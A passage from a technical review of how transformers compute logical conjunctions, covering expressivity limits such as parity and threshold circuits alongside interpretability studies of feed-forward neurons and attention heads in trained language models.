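A second layer can use the result of the first as a query. To compose two functions, such as finding the room of Ben's teacher, the first layer brings the teacher's name to the reading position and the second looks up that teacher's room. If a student can have several teachers and a teacher several rooms, answering "does any of Ben's teachers use room 12?" requires composing two relations. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues see no apparent way to do this with any fixed number of layers.

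Computing parity takes at least two layers. Chiang and Cholak's construction does it with two, and the one-layer proof rules out doing it with one. But the known two- and three-layer constructions make unusual assumptions. For example, Chiang and Cholak's position vectors depend on the length of the text, which is not available in advance to a model that processes text from left to right.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga avoid these assumptions with a four-layer construction that uses softmax attention and no normalization. Its position vectors do not depend on the text length, and it also works from left to right. Attention does most of the counting. The construction divides the text into a fixed number of groups, and for each group, attention finds the position whose number equals the group's count of 1s. The head reads from that position whether its number is odd or even. In the last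 layer, the feed-forward neurons do logic on these results, one bit per group, to compute the parity of the whole text.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute, including its feed-forward layers. They compare transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. If the precision of a transformer's numbers grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text, then for every length there is a threshold circuit that gives the same answers. The number of gates grows only as a power of the length, and the number of gate layers stays fixed. This is possible because such circuits can add many numbers, or divide one by another, in a fixed number of layers.

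The theorem does not rule out computing parity, since Rumelhart and colleagues' parity network is a threshold circuit with two layers of gates. It probably rules out evaluating logical formulas with unlimited nesting, such as "not (A and (B or not C))" extended to any depth. Most complexity theorists believe that threshold circuits of constant depth cannot do this, but nobody has proved it. Hahn points out that proving that softmax transformers cannot evaluate all such formulas would settle this long-standing question.

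Transformers with hard attention that picks a single position have a stricter limit. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga cite a 2022 result by Hao and colleagues that constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate these transformers. Such circuits cannot compute parity unless their size grows faster than any power of the input length.

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate results gets another pass for every token it writes. For parity, it can write the running parity after each bit, so each step requires only the XOR of two bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* uses average sensitivity to explain why this helps. Each step depends on very few bits, even when the final answer depends on all of them.

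## What feed-forward layers are found doing in trained models

One neuron is enough to write an AND into the residual stream, but training need not produce such neurons. A trained neuron that is most active when A and B both hold may be a clean AND gate, a plain sum of evidence or something in between:

| Neuron | Neither condition holds | One holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
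| $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three are most active on texts in which both conditions hold, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from a list of a neuron's strongest examples. The researcher also has to measure the neuron's activity when only one condition holds. To learn whether the model uses the neuron, the researcher has to change its activity or switch it off.

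### Neurons as stored patterns

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each neuron as a stored pair, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as the value. (These are not the keys and values of attention heads.) On this reading, the input weights detect a pattern in the text so far, and the output weights add content that suits what comes next. Later studies still build on this account.

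Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked ten neurons per layer at random and found the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then described any pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. In the lower layers, a neuron's passages often shared their last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

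Some of these descriptions sound like conjunctions. The students described one neuron in layer 6 as responding to military texts that end in "base" or "bases", but the strongest examples do not show how it responds to "base" in other texts. For another neuron, the paper prints all 25 passages, with two patterns, ending in "press" and being about the news. Twenty-one passages end in "press", but the students marked only three of those as news-related. Most are like "She decides not to press". Another passage is about news and ends in a different word. Either condition can therefore activate this neuron strongly without the other, so it is not an AND gate.

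Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, which gave a ranking of possible next tokens for each neuron. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of neurons had a top-ranked token that matched the one following the example that activated them most strongly, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In layers 1 to 10, the rate was close to zero. One neuron in layer 15 gives its highest score to "part", and "part" follows 92% of the 50 examples that activate it most strongly, including one that ends "owing in large". Such neurons look like if-then rules, but the test found this match in only a small minority of neurons.

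A layer's output is also a graded sum of contributions from many neurons. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical text, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from every individual neuron's top token.

The only intervention in this study was deleting words from the input. Deleting the last word changed the neurons' activity most, though less so in the upper layers. In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used their findings about output weights to control GPT-2's predictions and cut the toxicity of its text by almost 50%. This is evidence that the output weights influence what the model writes, but they did not test what activates the neurons.

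Later work supports part of this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few active features. But how trained models store facts is still unclear, according to *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which builds feed-forward layers that hold chosen facts.

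### Two names and a sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to trace, neuron by neuron, how the open language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They had a list of about 1,500 athletes and concentrated on two-token names, such as "Michael Jordan".

They reduced the relevant part of the model to five feed-forward layers, numbered 2 to 6, at the position of the surname. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 add a vector for the first name to the surname's vector at that position. From this sum, the five layers produce a vector from which a linear map can read the sport. The reduced model gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

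The task requires a nonlinear step. Suppose the model scored names for basketball with a weighted sum. Each first name and each surname would then add a fixed number, so the scores would satisfy

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both real players score above the threshold, at least one of the invented pairs does too. The problem arises only because names recur in different combinations. If every athlete had a different surname, a weighted sum could classify them all by surname alone.

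The simplest hypothesis the Google DeepMind team tested was that many neurons each compute an AND of a first name and a surname, then write every known fact about that person into the residual stream. Each neuron would do this for many athletes, as in the constructions for computation in superposition. All the neurons would take the two names directly as input, so layers 2 to 6 would not depend on one another.

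The experiments contradicted this. When the team replaced what one feed-forward layer passes to another with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for the connections from layer 2. That result alone would also fit a layer 2 that makes the same fixed change to every name. The team also collected nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan, including his college, his team and his shirt number, and switched off the neurons one at a time. If the same neurons retrieved every fact, switching one off should affect all nine facts similarly. Instead, the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. Only the effects on the year of his draft and the year of an Olympic Games were moderately correlated.

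The team also measured how much of an AND each neuron computed. For a neuron's average activity $E$, their measure, the nonlinear excess, is

$$E(\text{both names}) - E(\text{first name only}) - E(\text{surname only}) + E(\text{neither})$$

The excess is 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three neurons in the table at the start of this section, and −1 for an OR gate. They measured the excess in neurons that directly affect a head that reads out the sport, and calculated what share of it each neuron's own GELU had added. The median share was about 23%, so for a typical neuron, most of the excess was already in its input, and earlier layers had done much of the combining. The team warned that the experiment involved many subjective choices, although the result held up when they varied them.

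Their second hypothesis divided the work into two stages. Early layers would scramble each full name into its own vector, almost at right angles to every other name's vector, even for people who share a first name. Later layers would then look up the sport. Scrambling removes the problem with invented pairs, because a neuron in a later layer could use the sum of all the baseball players' scrambled vectors as its input weights without responding to any invented pair.

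The evidence for this was mixed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier cannot read the sport until the lookup begins, and then its accuracy jumps | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Early layers had larger outputs for known names |
| Early layers break the equation for the four names | Most layers' outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to breaking it completely |

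The first two results rule out a pure version of the hypothesis, in which the scrambling does not depend on the facts at all. The third result, broken linearity, shows that the layers respond to combinations of names, but not that training built a detector for any particular athlete. The team expected even an untrained layer to scramble names reasonably well, and Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random weights supports that expectation.

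One neuron in layer 5 was easier to describe. A randomly chosen baseball player activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time. Replacing its activity with the average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model uses it. The neuron combines evidence for a sport from many names rather than computing the AND of one first name and one surname. In part, it amplifies evidence for baseball that is already in the stream. It also responds to apparently unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links".

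The Google DeepMind team showed that five trained feed-forward layers turn a sum of two names into the right sport, but they could not say how the neurons do it. They concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the computation. Recall in the full model is even more complicated. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that it adds up several independent mechanisms.

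### Neurons for phrases

Two-word phrases pose a similar problem, since "social security" means something different from "social" and "security" separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in Pythia models that respond to 21 such phrases. They used sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier on the activity of only a few neurons in a layer. Their comparison texts contained each word of the phrase in other combinations, so they tested cases that a list of strongest examples leaves out.

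Every phrase had many single neurons that each separated it almost perfectly from the comparison texts. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who relied on those examples would have mistaken it for a detector of German words.

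Several neurons together can resolve this ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" and mostly not to either word alone. Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the three share few of these phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the researchers observed.

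A classifier can compute an AND with its own threshold. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a classifier could recognize from separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer". This doesn't explain the "social security" result, because each of the three neurons in that result already responds more to the whole phrase than to its parts. Those neurons behave like approximate AND gates shared by many phrases.

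The weights provide some independent support. The AND gate relies on a negative bias, and Gurnee and colleagues had predicted that neurons that share phrases in this way would combine large input weights with large negative biases. Neurons in the early layers of all the models tended to have this combination.

They did not report switching off the phrase neurons, so these results do not show how much the models rely on them. They did switch off neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text. Switching off one French neuron raised the smallest model's loss on French by 8% on average, but raised the loss of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, by only 0.2%.

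### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The causal evidence is more detailed for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They located the components that matter by activation patching, running the model on one prompt while replacing one component's output with its output on another prompt.

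When Llama3-8B solves an arithmetic problem, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From layer 16 onward, feed-forward layers at that position produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5%, are needed for most of the model's performance on each operation.

These neurons follow narrow rules. One activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind, counting a match when the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped sufficiently with those the rule covers.

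A rule about the result depends on both numbers, so a neuron that follows it combines two inputs. It can do this without being an AND gate. A gated neuron can multiply two weighted sums, and for a difference $d$, the product $(d-150)(180-d)$ is positive exactly when $d$ lies between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues describe when the neuron is active, but not how its weights and the earlier layers produce the range.

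The answer emerges from adding up many such rules. Here is an invented example for 226 − 68, in which each rule adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits it:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, so it has the highest total after the layers add the scores. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore gives 158, without any neuron having computed the AND of the rules.

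To test whether the model depends on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and dropped less on other prompts. The loss is only partial because other rules still support the right answer. For each prompt, they then switched off neurons whose rules fit its numbers. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

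The model's mistakes are also consistent with neurons adding graded amounts of support for an answer. On average, more neurons matched the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong than those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less total support. This system develops gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues found many of the final rules in much earlier training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, where those rules already accounted for most of the contribution of all such neurons at that stage.

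### Features in trained substitutes

Since a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, many researchers replace the feed-forward layer with a substitute that is easier to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines one such substitute, the transcoder, which turns the layer's input vector into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and reconstructs the layer's output from them. To test a feature, researchers change its value and add the resulting change in the transcoder's output to the real layer's output.

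Transcoders contain clear examples of conjunctions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, selected the best-matching feature and the best-matching neuron for each of 1,500 two-token phrases. In the text that activated each feature most strongly, the feature responded to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Yet the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on average at distinguishing texts with the phrase from texts without it. As with the neurons for "social security", a good score on this test does not mean that a neuron is dedicated to the phrase.

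However, the AND may belong to the transcoder instead of the model. A transcoder has its own nonlinear units, so it can combine two tokens itself while imitating the layer's output. Several results from Shabalin and Piotrowski support this concern. When they trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points, most features did not recur, and in most of their settings the majority of those that did corresponded to single neurons. They also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the features that match single neurons on their own, but the remaining features scored only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the original model represents the phrase features.

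In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found another apparent conjunction in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders to study a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. A "correct answer" feature on the option "1945" seemed to arise from two groups of features, one of which represents 1945 as the year the war ended. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on that option and strengthening it on another changed the model's answer, which shows that later attention heads use the feature. The intervention did not test whether the feature needs both groups, as an AND would.

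Recent work has therefore returned to neurons, with better methods for selecting them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a small trained correction. The resulting model matched the original model's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did.

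Many of the neurons in these newer studies are gated, so they roughly multiply two weighted sums. Sums of 3 and 3 give an output of 9, 1 and 5 give 5, and 0 and 6 give 0, although each pair adds up to 6. The response is between an AND and a graded sum, because both sums must be nonzero but the output also depends on their size. The product can also be negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

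Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the causal role of the neurons in arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues had earlier traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that closely match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The neurons' activity repeats as the numbers increase, and the neurons form groups according to the period of this repetition. The model depends on these neurons to combine two numbers, but their periodic responses differ from those of AND gates.

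## What attention heads are found doing in trained models

When Llama3-8B solves an arithmetic problem, its attention heads copy the numbers and its feed-forward layers produce the answer, as the common account predicts. But a head must also select which position to copy from, and in several trained models this selection depends on a condition involving more than one token.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found the best-known example, the induction head, in two-layer attention-only models. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, an induction head copies the token that followed it. In "Ada likes tea because Ada", the current token is the second "Ada", so the head raises the score of "likes".

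The rule takes two heads in successive layers. A first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token and copies its identity, so the vector at "likes" now also contains "Ada". In the second layer, the induction head's key reads this copied part, while its query reads the current token. Suppose a match scores 10, the start token scores 5 and everything else scores 0:

| Position | Previous token, held in the key | Score for the query "Ada" | Weight |
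|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 5 | 0.007 |
| Ada | start | 0 | below 0.001 |
| likes | Ada | 10 | 0.993 |
| tea | likes | 0 | below 0.001 |
| because | tea | 0 | below 0.001 |
| Ada | because | 0 | below 0.001 |

The query-key circuit does the matching, and the value-output circuit copies the token at the selected position. If the last word were "Ben", which has not appeared earlier, the start token would get 97% of the weight and the head would copy almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues also observed that their trained heads attend mostly to the start token when there is no match.

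The query-key product matches tokens by computing, for each token in the vocabulary, the AND of "this is the current token" and "this token came just before the earlier position". The score is the sum of these ANDs. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the match would be the negation of XOR, which is not a linear threshold function.

In a one-layer model, the key at "likes" depends only on the word "likes" and its position, so the score cannot depend on the words before "likes". The heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model copied more crudely, raising the score of an earlier token if it often follows the current token in general. A single layer can still do the task if its heads have enough capacity for the whole list, because the task is the lookup problem with names and rooms at separate positions.

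The evidence for the two-step account is good. The heads worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together does not help. Both the matching matrix and the copying matrix had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if each maps tokens to themselves, although Elhage and colleagues do not consider this measure conclusive. When they removed the paths in which a second-layer head copies the output of a first-layer head, the model's loss barely changed. So in this model, the first layer affects the second mainly by changing the second layer's attention scores.

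### Which pairs of features set a score

In a larger model, the vectors at both positions contain many features besides the tokens themselves. Kamath and colleagues developed a method for finding out which of these features produce an attention score. They use sparse autoencoders to write each vector approximately as a sum of features, then multiply out the query-key product:

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b \left(u_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, u_b\right)$$

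Here $f_a$ is the activity of feature $a$ at the reading position, $g_b$ is the activity of feature $b$ at the earlier position, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the features' directions. The full expansion also has terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. If $f_a = 2$, $g_b = 3$ and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Each feature-pair term is a graded AND, because it adds nothing if either feature is inactive.

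Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Two groups of heads, concordance heads and discordance heads, compare the stated colour with "banana" directly. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. In the concordance heads, yellow features in the query paired with banana features in the key raise the attention score, while red features paired with banana features lower it. These heads write features for a plausible property into the residual stream. The discordance heads have the opposite signs and write features for a mismatched statement.

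Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a yellow feature and strengthening a red one only in these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", features for numbers that go up in steps of five interact with the feature for 5.

In these heads, the query-key product encodes the condition "yellow and banana", and the value-output circuit determines what follows when that condition is met. The multiplication takes place in the model's own weights, so the evidence for this AND is stronger than the evidence for the conjunctions in transcoders.

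An attention score can also contain several ANDs. For a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". The score of "Sue" gets one contribution from the pair "Mary" and "token after Mary", and another from features at both positions that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. Pairing "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature contributes little. In a simpler text about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, which make up about 3% to 10% of all heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

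This method explains a position's score but not its weight after softmax, which can be large because all the other positions score low. It also does not explain how the features are computed. A feature such as "name of an aunt or uncle" already combines conditions, and earlier feed-forward layers may have computed it.

### A logic puzzle without feed-forward layers

Researchers at Purdue University and Google Research tested attention on explicit logic in *A Implies B* (2024). They trained small attention-only models on puzzles like this one:

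- Rules: if K, then D; if V, then E; if D or E, then A; if P, then T; if T, then S.
- Facts: K is true. V is false. P is true.
- Query: A.

The model must write a short proof, starting with the fact that settles the question. Here that fact is "K is true". If the third rule contained "D and E", it would be "V is false". The rules and facts appear in random order, and the variables come from a pool of 80. A model with three layers and three heads per layer got every token of the proof right on all test puzzles, and it was the smallest model tested that did so.

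The first token is the hardest because the model has not yet written any intermediate steps. The second layer writes a vector at the query position that indicates whether the query belongs to a linear chain, such as P to T to S, or one that contains an "and" or "or". On 500 puzzles about a linear chain, subtracting the average vector for linear chains made the model consistently give the right first token for the other chain. Adding it on puzzles about an "and" or "or" chain made the third layer put over 95% of its attention on the query position, as it does for linear chains, but on more than 90% of these puzzles the model did not give the first token of the linear chain. This makes sense because the model normally stores the answer for a linear chain at the query position before the third layer runs, and it had not computed that answer for these puzzles.

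The first two layers favour true variables when the chain uses "or" and false variables when it uses "and". Two third-layer heads carry information about which variables start the queried chain. In the example, K and P are true, and K and V start the chain, so only K meets both conditions. The researchers think the third layer probably combines the conditions this way, but they have not fully confirmed it. They did show that the third layer depends on the earlier result. When they replaced the second layer's vector at the answer position with the one from a copy of the puzzle that had "and" and "or" exchanged, accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%.

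Even without feed-forward layers, the model therefore learned to make its output depend on a logical operator and several truth values. Layer normalization gave it a source of nonlinearity besides attention. It trained on two million puzzles of a single form, so the result is weak evidence about what attention learns from ordinary text.

### The same kind of puzzle in Mistral and Gemma

The researchers then gave a shorter version of the puzzle to pretrained models, with two rules, three facts and a few solved examples in the prompt. On puzzles with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time and Mistral-7B about 70%. To find the heads that matter, the researchers used activation patching with a second prompt that differed only in the queried variable.

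They found four families of heads in both models. For Gemma-2-9B, they also tested whether 13 heads from these families are enough to make the output favor the right answer. They let these heads run normally and fixed all other heads to their outputs on the changed prompt. The score was 0.94, where 1 means that the output favors the right answer as strongly as usual and −1 means that it favors the answer to the changed prompt just as strongly.

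| Family | Where an example head attends | Result without this family |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Over 85% on the conclusion of the queried rule | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | About 50% on the queried variable | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | About 60% on the sentence with the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | About 80% on the variable that starts the proof | −1.11 |

(For the last three families, the percentages leave out attention to the solved examples.)

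The rule-locating heads match the queried variable with the conclusion of a rule, much as an induction head matches tokens. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the two rules in the prompt. The right answer stayed the same, but copying only the keys from the swapped prompt into these heads weakened the model's preference for it.

Replacing the output of any one feed-forward layer mostly had a small effect in these experiments, except for the first, which may act as an extension of the token vectors. But this test cannot detect the contribution of a layer that processes the rules and facts in the same way for every query, because its output is the same in both runs and replacing it changes nothing. The feed-forward layers also kept running in the test of the 13 heads, so the result shows that these heads carry the information that depends on the query, but not that they could solve the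 puzzle by themselves.

The smaller models didn't have to distinguish "and" from "or" either, since every such rule in their puzzles used "or". Gemma-2-27B solved puzzles with both kinds of rule, with 86% accuracy. It has additional heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the queried rule and strongly affect the answer when that word changes.

### Two heads and a repeated name

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and it seems to require a conditional rule, which is to predict the name that has not been repeated. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the task to a start marker, two names, one of the names again and a final marker, where the model predicts the other name. The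 models had no feed-forward layers or normalization, and their vectors had only eight entries.

A single layer with two heads solved the task perfectly. With one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. When Adhikari decomposed the output of the two-head model, one head mainly supported both names and the other mainly supported the right name against the wrong one. An idealized version for "John Mary Mary" is:

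| Name | Head that adds the first two names | Head that subtracts the repeated name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Any other name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are sums of yes/no facts about single positions, so the task needs less logic than its wording suggests. It is still difficult for one head, because the head applies the same value matrix at every position. Suppose a head's scores depend on position but not on the name. If the head raises the names it attends to, "John Mary Mary" requires more weight on the first position than on the other two together, and "Mary John Mary" requires more weight on the second than on the other two together, which cannot both hold. If the head lowers the names it attends to, names that are not in the text rank highest.

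Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names is the right answer. In a one-layer model, the head cannot be finding the answer in each text by matching names, because the query at the final marker is always the same and each position's score depends only on its own token and position. The ratio between the weights on the first two names is therefore the same whichever of them is repeated.

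An average over texts can still show such a pattern even when the head has matched nothing. Suppose the exponentiated score, ignoring the markers, is 10 for "Mary" and 1 for "John" at every position. The three weights are then 0.05, 0.48 and 0.48 in "John Mary Mary", and 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08 in "Mary John John". On average, the unrepeated name gets 0.44 and the other early name gets 0.28.

A second layer removes this restriction because its query can depend on what the first layer found. Adhikari's model with two layers and one head per layer also solved the task. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero. The evidence for both results is narrow. Six names allow only 60 different texts, and every training batch contained all of them, so there was no test on new texts.

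### Adding up support for an answer

The two heads in Adhikari's model reach the answer by addition, and large models do something similar when they recall facts. Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They split each head's effect on the next-token scores by the position it came from. They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
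- Relation heads read from "country" and raise the scores of many countries.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers at the final position raise the scores of many countries.

The subject heads add their facts even when the question is about something else. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The relation heads and the feed-forward layers give the right country no special preference. In a simplified version with one point from each side, the totals are:

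| Possible answer | About the Colosseum | A country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tennis | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only "Italy" meets both conditions, so it has the highest total, just as 158 did among the possible answers to 226 − 68. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six. One component adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The sum is positive only if both conditions hold.

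The final softmax gives "Italy" a high probability if its lead is large enough. Suppose "Italy" meets both conditions, 220 other tokens meet one, and 50,000 meet neither. If each condition met adds 5 to a token's score, "Italy" gets a probability of only 21%. If each adds 10, it gets 99%. As with attention weights, the score needed to reach a given probability grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors.

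This substitute for AND has limits. The residual stream holds the totals, in which "Rome" and "Spain" each have half as much support as "Italy", so a later layer does not receive a 1 for "Italy" and a 0 for the others. Strong support from one side can also outweigh moderate support from both. If the subject heads gave "Rome" 3 points, it would beat "Italy".

Addition also fails when two answers meet both conditions. Marie Curie was born in Poland and worked in France, so both countries are linked to her. For someone born in France who worked in Poland, the two answers are swapped. France is the right answer if the question is about the second person or asks where the person worked, but not both. This is XOR, so no sum of separate contributions from the person and the relation can answer all four questions. The model needs a step in which the person and the relation interact.

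Factual recall in Pythia is not purely additive, because the attention patterns of some subject heads depend on the relation, and the vectors at the relation's tokens already contain information about the subject when the mixed heads read them. The subject heads also depend on facts that early feed-forward layers have retrieved.

Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. The study measured the feed-forward layers' direct effect on the output at one position, so their preference for a whole category is only part of what they do.

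### When attention patterns mislead

An attention pattern that fits a rule is weak evidence that the model follows the rule, and a model may have learned a rule even if its attention pattern has no visible structure. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". The obvious way to predict it is for a head to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

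In one experiment, two-layer transformers with one head per layer all predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. Most of their attention patterns did not follow the obvious method, and the patterns differed widely between models trained from different random starting weights. On one test text, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.27, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. Models that had to give every position equal weight still reached over 99% accuracy.

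Equal weights can work because the value vectors of matching brackets can cancel. In "( [ ]", the values of "[" and "]" then add up to zero, which leaves only the contribution of "(". The feed-forward layers can determine the right closing bracket from it. The attention pattern of such a model does not show the condition that the model has learned. Wen and colleagues prove that, for long texts, an accurate model of this type must come close to this cancellation, whatever its attention patterns.

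Studying a single weight matrix can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers that compute different functions can have the same weights in any one matrix, if the models are large enough. They see no conflict between this result and work that traces a whole circuit through a particular model. For example, the evidence for the concordance heads and the rule-locating heads comes from changing specific inputs to the heads and measuring the effect on the answer, as well as from where the heads attend.

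## What happens when one component is removed or frozen

Changing the inputs to a head in a trained model tests what that model relies on, while training a new model without a component tests whether the remaining components can learn to compensate for its absence.

### Rank collapse

A theorem in *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) gave one reason to think that attention needs feed-forward layers. It applies to stacks of attention layers with no feed-forward layers and no residual connections, so each layer replaces the vectors instead of adding to them. If the weights and the initial differences between positions are small enough, the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector. This is called rank collapse because the matrix with these vectors as its rows approaches rank one.

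The collapse speeds up as the vectors become more similar. Each head outputs an average, which brings the vectors closer together. Once they are similar, every position has nearly the same attention pattern and receives nearly the same average. The difference that remains after a layer is at most a constant times the cube of the difference before it. If the constant is 1, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three.

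Dong and colleagues found that feed-forward layers can slow the collapse, while residual connections can stop it because they keep the old vectors in the sum. When they removed the residual connections from three trained language models, the vectors collapsed quickly even with the feed-forward layers in place. They cautioned that those layers were then receiving inputs unlike any in training. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the importance of residual connections than of feed-forward layers.

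Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that the collapse also happens with left-to-right masks, and that it is slower if each position can attend only to nearby ones. They also refuted the 2021 paper's claim that layer normalization plays no role, by showing that with suitable value matrices, rescaling the vectors after each layer can prevent complete collapse even without residual connections.

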